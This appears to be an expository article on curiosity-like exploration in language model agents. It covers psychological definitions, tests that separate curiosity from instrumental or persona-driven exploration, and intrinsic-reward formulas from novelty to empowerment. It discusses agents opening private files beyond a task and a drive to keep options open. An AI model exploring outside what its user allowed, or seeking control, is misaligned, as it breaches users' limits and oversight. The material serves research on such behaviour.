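# Curiosity-like exploration in language model agents and its consequences for safety

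## What counts as a curiosity-like drive

Curiosity is the tendency to seek information, novelty or understanding for their own sake. Psychologists have studied it in people and animals for more than a century. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have also built versions of it into artificial agents, usually by rewarding a program for reaching unfamiliar situations or for getting better at predicting its surroundings. Language model agents sometimes look around, run experiments or set themselves challenges without being asked. This can help an agent learn, but it can also take the agent into files and systems that its user meant it to leave alone. Whether such behaviour counts as curiosity depends on why the agent explores, and an agent can take the same action for quite different reasons.

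### Agents, policies and rewards

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a short word or part of a word. It produces a reply by sampling from these probabilities one token at a time. A language model agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can observe an environment and act in it over many steps. For example, a coding agent reads a user's request, writes a command to list the files in a folder, receives the computer's output as new text, and writes its next command based on that output.

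Much of the vocabulary for agents comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*, written π(*a* | *s*). Learning changes the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. To do this, the agent must balance exploitation, which means taking the action with the best record so far, against exploration, which means trying something that may turn out better or worse. Programmers can tie the reward to success at an assigned task, such as a point for every bug fixed. They can also compute it from what the agent learns, sees or can do, which makes it an intrinsic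 reward.

In a language model agent, the model is the policy and the text of the session so far acts as the state. Developers often use reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, but they normally stop before release. A deployed agent therefore usually receives no reward while it works. Any curiosity it has must be part of the policy it learned in training and appear as a pattern in its actions.

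Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If a bug is equally likely to be in any of eight files, the uncertainty is three bits, because finding it takes three yes-or-no questions that each halve the candidates. In general, the uncertainty over possibilities with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits. An agent that is 90% sure which of two files holds the bug has only about 0.47 bits of information left to gain.

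### Intrinsic motivation in psychology

Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic motivation as doing it because it leads to a separable outcome. The distinction arose because the dominant psychological theories of the 1940s and 1950s, which traced behaviour to outside rewards or bodily needs such as hunger, had difficulty explaining why rats explored mazes and monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles without being offered food. Robert White argued in 1959 that play and exploration come from a need to have effects on one's surroundings, which he called effectance. Daniel Berlyne tied curiosity to novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity, properties that depend on comparing one piece of information with another. He also distinguished the desire for a particular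 piece of information from a general appetite for stimulation. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, use the monkeys at their puzzles as an example of the desire for particular information, and rats that prefer unfamiliar parts of a maze as an example of the general appetite.

Edward Deci devised a way to measure intrinsic motivation by observing behaviour. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes his experiment, in which two groups of people solved spatial puzzles over three sessions. One group earned a dollar per puzzle in the second session only. In the middle of the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room for some minutes, and participants could continue the puzzles, read magazines or do as they liked while someone secretly timed them. The paid group spent much less of the break on puzzles in the last session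 than in the first, while the unpaid group's time fell less. With 24 participants, the difference was only marginally significant. The "free choice" measure has held up better than that result, and experiments that leave a language model agent in an environment without a task derive from it.

A motive can be internal to an agent without being intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, give the example of a child who does homework to get a dream job later. The child's motive is internal but extrinsic, because the homework is a means to the job. Similarly, training may have built a strong tendency to complete tasks into a language model's weights, but exploration that serves this tendency is still extrinsic.

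### Four reasons for opening a folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program that calculates invoices. The error message points to one file. The same directory contains a folder called "old_trials". Neither the request nor the error message mentions this folder, but the agent opens it.

An agent that opens an unfamiliar folder may do so only because of random variation in the model's output. The model draws each token by chance, so a command with a 2% probability will appear in about two of every hundred runs. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language model agents explore only stochastically. The weights stay fixed while the agent works, and common techniques, such as raising the randomness of the output or generating many attempts, change how developers sample from the model without steering it towards what it could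 learn. But a model with fixed weights can still give high probability to opening whatever is unfamiliar. Chance explains which runs open the folder, but not why the probability is 2% rather than 60%. Amayuelas and colleagues allow for something like this. Where the relevant computation may happen inside a model, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the model has none.

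The agent may instead open the folder because it expects the contents to help with the bug, which is instrumental exploration. Suppose the agent estimates a 10% chance of finding an older, working version of the invoice code, which would save it 30 steps. Looking then saves three steps on average and takes one, so the information is worth getting. The exploration is still instrumental even if the estimate is quite wrong.

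The agent may also open the folder because doing so fits its persona, the character the model is trained or instructed to present. The developer's instructions may describe the agent as an inquisitive engineer who loves to understand every part of a project, or training may have produced such a character without any instruction.

Finally, the agent may explore for the sake of exploring. A curiosity-like drive is a stable tendency to seek novelty, information or control even when doing so serves no other goal. An agent with such a drive would open the folder even if the bug were already fixed. Control has a formal measure called empowerment, which is roughly the number of distinct futures an agent can reliably bring about.

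These reasons can work together, and one mixed case is hard to classify. Kidd and Hayden imagine a monkey that has learned or evolved to seek information in most situations because doing so is usually useful. An agent trained on thousands of coding tasks could acquire the same habit and open folders without expecting to find anything in particular. Kidd and Hayden doubt that an observer can tell such a habit from true curiosity, and prefer to call any drive for information curiosity. Lopez Cervera, Wang and Hayden, in *Systems neuroscience of curiosity*, keep the narrower definition, a demand for information that has no instrumental benefit. The narrower definition is more useful for language model agents because researchers can test for it. If an agent keeps looking when it has good evidence that looking is pointless, its habit counts as a drive, however it arose.

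"Drive" here describes behaviour. The psychologist Robert Woodworth took the word from mechanics, where it means "the supply of energy that puts [a machine] in motion" (quoted in Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). Some writers include feeling in their definition of curiosity. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* discusses the view of Carruthers and Williams, who define curiosity as an emotion-like state that takes the form of a question. The behavioural definition leaves open whether a language model agent feels anything when it opens a folder.

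### Tests that separate the reasons

Each reason predicts something different once a researcher changes the circumstances.

| Reason for opening the folder | The folder cannot help | Opening it has a cost | A neutral prompt replaces the original | Nothing is left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Same rate | Same rate | Roughly the same rate | Same rate |
| Belief that it will help | Stops | Continues while the expected benefit is larger | Continues | Stops |
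| Persona | Continues if it suits the character | Depends on the character | Stops if the persona came from the prompt | May continue |
| Curiosity-like drive | Continues | Continues at a modest cost | Continues | Fades, if the drive is for novelty or information |

Animal experiments show how to make information useless to the subject. In one experiment that Kidd and Hayden describe, monkeys chose between two gambles with the same odds and the same juice, delivered after the same 2.25 seconds. One gamble immediately showed a cue that revealed the outcome. The monkeys reliably chose it, although they could do nothing with the knowledge. A researcher could test the invoice agent similarly by letting it fix the bug, showing it that every check passes, and leaving "old_trials" accessible. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a sharper comparison between actions of similar value for the task, to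 see whether the agent prefers the more informative one. For example, the agent could choose between two equally irrelevant folders, one of which it has already read. Their full test also requires the preference to disappear when researchers disable the internal signal behind it, so researchers would first have to find such a signal in the model.

*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that some animals may prefer useless information because they are drawn to cues they associate with food, rather than because they want to reduce uncertainty. Pigeons show little interest in cues that announce only bad outcomes, even though these cues also reduce uncertainty. Rats, by contrast, keep their preference even when no conspicuous signal announces the reward. A language model agent could, like the pigeons, be attracted to a cue such as the folder name "old_trials"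 if folders with similar names often contained solutions during training. To find out, researchers would need to vary both the names and the contents of folders.

How much an agent will give up for information shows how strong its preference is. In Kidd and Hayden's account, monkeys valued advance information about a reward at about 25% of the reward itself, and Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons and starlings chose the informative option even when it gave five times less reward. In *Metacognition of curiosity* (Kim, Sakaki and Murayama, 2023), 243 people played a game in which a card worth 50 or 100 points turned over after five seconds. They could turn it over sooner, sometimes by giving up 10 or 20 points, but this didn't change the result. They looked early less often when they had to give up more points, and so few gave up 20 that the researchers dropped that option from one version.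 The invoice agent could be made to give up some of the steps it has left for other work. Researchers should vary the number of steps, because an agent that opens the folder equally often regardless of the number may not have registered the loss.

Kim and colleagues also found that people underestimated how often they would look. An agent's own statement about whether it is curious is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour, and such statements change easily with the prompt. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose in a separate session, but a one-sentence prefix changed both ratings and choices. Promising $1,000 made a model more likely to pick a task, and warning that effort would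 make no difference led models to avoid it strongly. These experiments used assigned tasks and older models and did not test curiosity directly, but they make it risky to infer a stable tendency from behaviour under a single prompt.

So the researcher should rewrite the invoice request in several ways and remove the inquisitive engineer persona from the prompt. If the agent stops opening the folder, that persona was probably responsible. If it continues, a persona learned in training could still be responsible. Instructing the agent to play an incurious clerk would not resolve this, since an agent with a real drive might also comply. A trained character meets the behavioural definition of a drive if, under every ordinary prompt, it seeks useless information even when it must give something up to get it. Learning more about where the tendency came from would require studying the agent's training.

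The remaining test is whether interest fades. Ajuwon and colleagues note that researchers have measured curiosity in animals by how strongly they respond to a new object and how quickly that response declines. A curious agent should lose interest in "old_trials" once it has read everything there, and should return if a new file appears. The folder is new again to an agent that starts each session without notes, so the researcher has to run the comparison within one session or let the agent keep a record. A drive for control, unlike curiosity, need not fade, because an option can stay valuable long after the agent knows all about it.

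An agent that passed all four tests would still fall short of what Amayuelas and colleagues call a curious agent, because they require a particular mechanism. The agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions that it expects will improve them, and retain what it learned after the original observations have left its context. Behavioural tests can support the claim that an agent has this mechanism, but they do not show how the model produces the behaviour. The behavioural definition is the better starting point for safety, because an agent that opens private files can do the same damage whatever mechanism leads it to open them.

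### Three senses of "arises unprompted"

Reports that curiosity "arises unprompted" in an agent can mean that nobody gave it a task, that nobody told it to be curious, or that no training rewarded curiosity. Each of these can be true without the others. The invoice agent had a task, but its visit to "old_trials" could still be unprompted in the ordinary sense that no instruction mentioned exploring. An agent with no task may have been told to explore freely, and its exploring would then be prompted in that sense.

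A setting can also suggest an activity when no task is assigned. Deci's participants had no assignment during the break, but they had just been solving puzzles at an experimenter's request, and more puzzles were available. An agent's context can contain similar hints, such as a list of tools or a record of earlier work, that make some activities far more likely than others.

Claims about training are the strongest and the hardest to establish. Psychologists had the same problem with animals. When rats explored without any reward, a behaviourist could always reply that some earlier, unnoticed reinforcement had taught them to. Ryan and colleagues consider this an unsatisfactory explanation. It is much more plausible for a language model, since developers may have rewarded it on very many tasks where looking around, for example by opening folders, led to success, even if they never explicitly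 rewarded curiosity. Unlike a rat's history, a model's training leaves records, so a developer who has kept them can check whether this happened.

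## Novelty, surprise and information gain

When a designer builds curiosity into a program as an intrinsic reward, the reward formula defines what the program learns to seek, so observers do not have to infer the drive from behaviour. Designers have rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, for failing to predict what happens, and for learning. These usually occur together, but when they do not, an agent can spend all its time watching something that teaches it nothing.

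The differences are easy to calculate for an agent that can flip each of three coins as often as it likes. The agent knows that the fair coin lands heads half the time. The fixed coin always lands on the same side, and the biased coin lands on one side 90% of the time. For both of these, the agent does not know which side it is and starts with even odds. Before the first flip, it therefore gives heads a probability of one half for all three coins.

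### Counting visits

A novelty bonus is high for rarely visited states and falls with each visit. The usual form is

*r*(*s*) = β / √*N*(*s*)

where *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to state *s* and β sets the weight of novelty against other rewards. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an algorithm of this type, which counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state and plans for the sum of expected reward and bonus. The square root comes from statistics, because the typical error of an estimated average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Someone who estimates how often a fair coin lands heads will typically be off by about 5 percentage points after 100 flips and by 2.5 after 400.

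An agent that maximises this bonus goes where it has been least. As its counts rise, the bonuses shrink everywhere and any task reward gradually comes to determine what it does. The agent earns β for its first flip of a coin, 0.71β for the second and 0.1β for the hundredth. The bonuses are the same for all three coins, so the agent flips the fair coin as often as the others, even though it can learn nothing from flipping it.

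Counting fails when an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, as with the screens of a video game. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the count with a pseudo-count, derived from a model that assigns a probability to every screen. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before the agent sees it and ρ′ after one more viewing, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A rise from 1% to 2% gives a pseudo-count of about 1, while a rise from 1% to 1.01% gives about 99, because the extra viewing hardly changed the model. Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must cross deadly rooms to collect a few widely scattered rewards. Most earlier agents scored close to zero and saw little of the first level's 24 rooms. The agent with the pseudo-count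 bonus learned to get through 15 of them consistently.

### Prediction error and the noisy TV

An agent can also earn reward for being surprised. It learns a model that predicts its next observation, and its reward is the prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define this reward as

*r* = −log *p*(*x*′ | *x*, *a*)

where *x* is the current observation, *a* the action and *x*′ the observation that follows. With logarithms to base two, the result is in bits. In practice they had a neural network predict a set of features of the next screen, and used the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.

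The first flip of each coin yields 1 bit of surprise. After that, the fixed coin yields none, because the agent knows how it will land. Once the agent has learned which side the biased coin favours, that side yields 0.15 bits and the rare side 3.32 bits, an average of 0.47 bits per flip. The fair coin continues to yield 1 bit on every flip. An agent that maximises surprise will therefore end up flipping only the fair coin.

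Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which such an agent finds a television showing static. Watching does not improve its predictions of the next picture, so the reward never falls and the agent keeps watching. A surprise-seeking language model agent could likewise get stuck rerunning a command that prints random numbers. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 proposal used prediction errors directly as rewards, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that the problem emerged quickly.

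In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed a remedy. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after a step, then measured surprise only in the features the network had learned. Static on a distant television does not help identify the agent's action, so it is largely absent from those features. The remedy fails when the agent holds the remote control, because the unpredictable picture then depends on the agent's actions. Burda and Pathak showed this in a simulated maze containing a television that the agent could control. The fair coin poses a similar problem because the agent flips it.

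Surprise works much better in environments with little randomness. Burda and colleagues trained agents on surprise alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, without giving them the score or telling them when a game had ended. With Pathak's features, the agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, each hit made the pattern of bricks more complicated and the game less predictable. Losing the last life restored the full wall, which the agent had seen many times, so it learned to avoid dying although survival itself was not rewarded. In a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones. The researchers suggest that the good results partly reflect skilled game design, which places interesting events along the way to a high score.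 Settings such as an office network or a folder of invoices are not designed this way.

### Random network distillation

A large prediction error can mean that the agent has seen few similar situations, which is what a designer wants to reward. It can also mean that the outcome is random, that the model lacks the necessary information or capacity, or that training has not found the best predictor available. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed randomness and missing information from this list by giving the agent a different prediction problem. Their reward is

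*r*(*x*) = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

Here *f* is a neural network with fixed random weights that turns each observation *x* into a list of numbers. The predictor *f̂* is a second network that trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers. The numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor can learn them because the same observation always produces the same ones. The predictor's error tends to be small for observations like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

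To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, using many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. An agent that maximises this reward behaves much like one that counts visits, except that it also treats a state as familiar when it resembles states it has seen. With the coins, the predictor only has to learn the images of heads and tails, so the reward falls close to zero for all three coins, including the fair one.

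With this reward alone, agents consistently found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. When the researchers added the game's rewards, their best agent often found 22 of the 24. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers an explanation for why this method works. It proves that for idealised, infinitely wide networks, the expected prediction error equals the variance among many networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The reward is therefore high where the data leave room for these networks to disagree. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) replaces the single random network with a distribution of random networks and reports that this makes exploration more reliable.

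Random network distillation copes with some kinds of noise better than others. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), it still led the agent through an entire maze under some kinds of noise, but did much worse when the agent no longer had a guaranteed 75% chance of seeing its surroundings undisturbed. In a small maze without such noise, the rewards eventually vanished, so the agent no longer had an incentive to explore. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading as a serious drawback, along with the method's dependence on how the random network is initialized. The fading would be an advantage for a designer who wants an agent to finish exploring and return to its task.

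### Learning progress

Another way to deal with noise is to reward improvement in prediction. If *e*ₙ is the agent's error on some activity and *e*ₙ₊₁ its error after one more observation, its learning progress is *e*ₙ − *e*ₙ₊₁. Schmidhuber proposed such a reward in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed the approach in 2007. An agent that maximises learning progress stays with an activity while it is improving, and leaves when it has mastered the activity or cannot get better at it.

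The fair coin offers no progress, because the agent's expected surprise is 1 bit before and after every flip. With the fixed coin, the expected surprise falls from 1 bit to zero after one flip. With the biased coin, it falls on average from 1 bit to 0.68 after the first flip, to 0.59 after the second, and eventually to 0.47, where it stays.

These averages do not show how hard progress is to measure in practice. One time in ten, the first flip of the biased coin shows the rare side and misleads the agent. Its expected surprise then rises to about 2.26 bits, so its progress is negative. The agent cannot observe this directly because it does not know which side the coin favours. It has to compare its recent errors with earlier ones, but with this coin the errors keep jumping between small and large even when there is nothing left to learn, so the agent needs many flips to tell real progress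 from luck. Burda and colleagues add that such methods tend to need a lot of computation and are hard to scale up, which is one reason they looked for a simpler bonus.

### Information gain

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is considering several hypotheses *h* about its environment, with probabilities *p*(*h*), and an observation *x* changes these to *p*(*h* | *x*). The gain is

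*IG*(*x*) = Σₕ *p*(*h* | *x*) log₂ [*p*(*h* | *x*) / *p*(*h*)]

Mathematicians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old. It is zero if the beliefs stay the same. The agent must choose an experiment before seeing the result, so it uses the expected information gain, the average of *IG*(*x*) over all possible observations, weighted by how likely the agent considers each one. An agent that maximises this average chooses the experiment whose result it expects to change its beliefs most.

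If the biased coin first lands heads, the odds that it favours heads move from 50:50 to 90:10. The gain is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, and tails would give the same figure. The second flip has an expected gain of 0.21 bits and the third 0.12. One flip of the fixed coin settles the question and yields log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The fair coin yields nothing, because the agent already knows it is fair.

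Expected surprise is the sum of expected information gain and noise, where noise is the average surprise that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The first flip of each coin has 1 bit of expected surprise. This is all noise for the fair coin, all information gain for the fixed coin, and 0.53 bits of gain plus 0.47 bits of noise for the biased coin. An agent that seeks surprise therefore values the three first flips equally. An agent that seeks information gain avoids the noisy TV because its reward excludes noise.

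| Reward | Fair coin | Fixed coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | β, 0.71β, 0.58β and so on | Same | Same |
| Surprise | 1 bit on every flip | 1 bit, then 0 | 1 bit at first, averaging 0.47 in the long run |
| Random network distillation | Falls towards 0 once both sides are familiar | Falls towards 0 once the one side is familiar | Falls towards 0 once both sides are familiar |
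| Learning progress (average) | 0 | 1 bit, then 0 | 0.32 bits, then 0.09, falling to 0 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 1 bit, then 0 | 0.53 bits, then 0.21, falling to 0 |

The count bonus for the fair coin shrinks only because a coin has just two outcomes. A television with 100 black or white dots can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so an agent that counts each picture separately would find almost every one new. Agents that use counts have reliably avoided noisy TVs in simple grid mazes, where states repeat.

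Some researchers define information gain as the drop in the agent's uncertainty, which can give a different figure for a single observation. If the biased coin lands heads and then tails, the agent is back at even odds. Its uncertainty has risen by 0.53 bits, so by this definition the second flip earned a negative reward. The divergence between its beliefs before and after that flip is 0.74 bits. The two definitions always have the same expected value, which is 0.21 bits for the second flip.

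Information gain is hard to use mainly because the agent needs a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, and the calculation is often infeasible for complex models. Bellemare and colleagues connected information gain to counting by proving that, for a broad class of models, the information gain from a state is never more than 1 divided by its pseudo-count. Information gain therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/*N*, while the usual count bonus shrinks only as 1/√*N*. They combined this with Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng's earlier result that no bonus shrinking as fast as 1/*N* can guarantee nearly optimal performance on a task. An agent guided only by the information it expects from its next observation may therefore stop exploring too soon to do its task well.

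Developers have also tried curiosity bonuses in training language models. Amayuelas and colleagues object that one such bonus measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output, rather than how its environment responds.

### What looking is worth

None of these rewards depends on whether the agent can use what it finds. The value of information does. It is the best result the agent can expect if it looks before deciding, minus the best result it can expect if it decides straight away:

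*VoI* = E[max over decisions *d* of E(*U* | *d*, *x*)] − max over decisions *d* of E(*U* | *d*)

Here *U* is how good the outcome is, and E is the expected value. For the invoice agent, the folder "old_trials" had a value of information of three steps, which is the average number of steps that looking in it saves.

In a betting version of the coin example, the agent guesses how a coin will land and wins $10 if it is correct. Before guessing, it may watch one practice flip. Without the practice flip, it has an even chance of winning with any of the coins, so its expected winnings are $5. After seeing one practice flip of the fixed coin, it is certain to win. After seeing one of the biased coin, its best guess is that the same side will come up again, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

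| Coin | Expected information gain from one practice flip | Expected winnings without it | Expected winnings with it | Value of looking | Value of looking when there is no bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 bits | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Fixed | 1 bit | $5.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| Biased | 0.53 bits | $5.00 | $8.20 | $3.20 | $0 |

Removing the bet doesn't change the information gain from any flip, but it reduces the value of every flip to zero. An agent that explores only instrumentally would stop flipping, while one that seeks information for its own sake would still flip the fixed coin once and the biased coin several times. If the bet stood and practice flips cost $4 each, the instrumental agent would buy one flip of the fixed coin and none of the biased coin.

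Even with the bet in place, an observation can be informative without raising the agent's expected winnings. A second practice flip of the biased coin has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits, yet the agent's chance of winning stays at 82%. If the second flip agrees with the first, the agent keeps its guess. If it disagrees, the agent is back at even odds and gains nothing by changing its guess. A third flip can break the tie, and together the second and third flips raise the expected winnings by about $0.58. Someone watching an agent to tell curiosity from usefulness may therefore see a single extra observation as pointless when it is part of a sensible plan.

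Information can also be valuable when the expected information gain is tiny. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder and is 99% sure that it is a spare copy. Checking would resolve only 0.08 bits of uncertainty on average. But if the folder were the only copy and held 100 hours of work, checking would save an average of one hour of work, which is usually far longer than the check takes. An agent that chose its actions by information gain alone would probably investigate something else. Curiosity can therefore prompt some of the same checks as care, but it can't replace care.

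### Agents that seek only knowledge

Laurent Orseau introduced knowledge-seeking agents in 2011. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an agent whose goal is to explore its world as well as possible, without a teacher or any external reward. The agent considers every environment in a very large class, gives each a starting probability, and updates these probabilities as it acts.

Orseau's agent earned more for observations it had considered less likely. In a world without randomness this amounts to seeking knowledge, because an observation can be uncertain only if the agent does not yet know which world it is in. In a random world the agent runs straight into the noisy-TV problem. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. In a simplified notation, the new agent chooses the policy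 that maximises

*V* = Σᵥ *w*ᵥ Σₓ *v*(*x*) log₂ [*v*(*x*) / ξ(*x*)]

where *w*ᵥ is the probability that the agent gives to environment *v*, *x* is a whole sequence of future observations, *v*(*x*) is the chance of that sequence in environment *v*, and ξ(*x*) is the average of these chances over all the environments. For one flip of the fixed coin, each possible coin gives probability 1 to the side that comes up, while the average gives it ½. The formula then yields 1 bit, the same figure as before. Because it covers whole sequences, the agent will cross an uninteresting corridor to reach a room where it expects to learn more.

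Orseau and colleagues prove that this agent learns to predict correctly even the consequences of actions it does not take. They also show that it does not mistake noise for information and that it avoids actions that lead into traps, which are states it cannot escape. A trap that ends its learning would prevent it from discovering anything it could have found out elsewhere, but the agent can take this into account only if it already assigns the trap some probability.

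If an agent's starting beliefs have finite entropy, meaning that its total uncertainty is a finite number of bits, it can never expect to gain more information in total than that number. This is because each bit of information gain removes, on average, one bit of uncertainty, and uncertainty cannot fall below zero. For the biased coin, the limit is 1 bit, however often the agent flips it. An agent that considers 1,024 environments equally likely starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. If it explores only when it expects to gain at least 0.1 bits, it will explore at most 100 times on average. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) use the same reasoning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* to explain why exploration becomes rarer in agents that explore only when the expected gain is high enough. They also prove that agents with a certain strong guarantee of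 eventual success must keep trying everything.

A surprise-seeking agent has no such limit, since every flip of a fair coin is as surprising as the last. The count bonus has no limit either, because the sum of β/√*N* over all visits grows without end even as each term shrinks. Even when total information gain is limited, the limit can be very large. An agent in a company's computer network might be uncertain about millions of independent facts, and would not run out of things to learn during any realistic task. There is also no limit if the agent is trying to learn a quantity exactly. If a coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, the total gain keeps growing with the number of flips, though slowly. Going from 100 flips to 10,000 adds only about 3.3 bits.

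Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built approximate versions of these agents and placed them in small mazes. Each maze had a dispenser tile that gave a reward at random, 75% of the time. In the simplest version, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. Once they had found it, its payouts were the only thing they could not predict, and the surprise-seeking agents stayed there, "hooked on noise" in the researchers' words. The agent that sought information gain had nothing more to learn and wandered at random. A pure knowledge-seeker that has learned everything keeps acting because its reward gives it no reason to prefer stopping to any other action. When the researchers also made the maze's layout uncertain, the information-gain agent walked past the dispenser and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by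 step 440.

### Comparing the rewards in simulation

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment. They generated mazes of rooms and corridors and placed agents in them, each pursuing one of the rewards. Some mazes had a room where actions led to a random neighbouring state, a kind of noisy TV. Others had a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, or a room with shortcuts to distant places. The researchers measured how quickly the agents discovered every state, how accurate their model of the maze became, and how evenly they visited the states.

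Across 135 types of maze, information gain worked best on average for discovering states and building an accurate model, and novelty worked best for visiting states evenly. Surprise did nearly as well as information gain at first, but once the surprise-seeking agents had learned enough, they spent much of their time in the random room. Empowerment did badly because agents estimate that they would have little control in unfamiliar places, where they do not know what their actions will do. A reward that combined novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures.

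Which agents explored fastest depended on the maze's layout. Agents seeking surprise or information gain try every available action. This slowed them down in mazes where many actions led back to the room that was hard to leave, and novelty-seeking agents discovered those mazes faster. Novelty-seeking agents did poorly in mazes with many branches because they sometimes left actions untried to head for a rarely visited state they already knew how to reach. A reward that leads an agent to explore one environment thoroughly may therefore lead it to miss large parts of another.

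Gruaz and colleagues also tested how useful the exploration was when the maze contained a reward. Information gain did best if the reward was present from the start, or if it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told where. Novelty did best if the reward appeared after 2,000 steps without any announcement, because the agent was still visiting every part of the maze. It kept doing so because their formula defines novelty as −log of the share of all visits that went to a state. If an agent has visited 100 states equally often, each one gives a novelty reward of about 6.6 bits, however many visits it has had. A β/√*N* bonus would have shrunk by then. Whether a novelty-seeking agent eventually explores less therefore depends on whether its reward uses shares or absolute numbers of visits.

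When the researchers calculated all six rewards along the path of a randomly moving agent that was still learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, but the two drives produced very different behaviour in the long run. A short record of what an agent looked at may therefore not be enough to identify its drive, because it could fit both equally well. An experiment that includes a source of pure noise is much better at separating them.

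The simulated agents had perfect memory, exact counts and no initial knowledge of their maze. A language model agent differs most on the last point because, as Amayuelas and colleagues note, its training has already given it a great deal of general knowledge. It may be able to predict nearly every word in a project's folder of standard licence texts without ever having opened the folder. By a visit count the folder is completely new, but the agent would gain almost no information from reading it. A researcher who uses unvisited folders to test an agent's curiosity therefore has to decide whether their contents should also be hard to predict.

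## Empowerment and the drive to keep options open

Designers can also reward an agent for control over its surroundings. The usual measure of control is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They pointed out that animals strive for control and people for money and power, which are useful for many purposes. They also argued that players of board games such as Othello should prefer to have more moves available. They advise an agent with no better guide to "keep your options open". An agent that follows this advice may behave very differently from a curious one, because it can have many options in a place it already knows well.

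### How many futures an agent can choose between

Klyubin and colleagues treat the environment as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing an action, or a sequence of actions, and then observes the state that follows. If that state reveals exactly which action the agent chose, the whole message has got through. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information it can carry under any way of choosing actions:

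*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of Σₐ *p*(*a*) Σₛ *p*(*s* | *a*) log₂ [*p*(*s* | *a*) / *p*(*s*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the agent chooses action *a*, *p*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that *a* leads to state *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the overall probability of reaching *s*. If each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different results, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains.

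| What the agent can do | Calculation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| Stay, or step to any of four neighbouring squares | log₂ 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Set a lamp on or off with a switch that fails 10% of the time | 1 − 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Press buttons that have no effect | log₂ 1 | 0 bits |

With the unreliable switch, the agent does best to choose "on" and "off" equally often, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Knowing the agent's choice reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the choice accounts for 0.53 bits. A switch that always did the opposite of its label would give a full bit, because the agent could still choose the result, while a switch that failed half the time would give zero bits.

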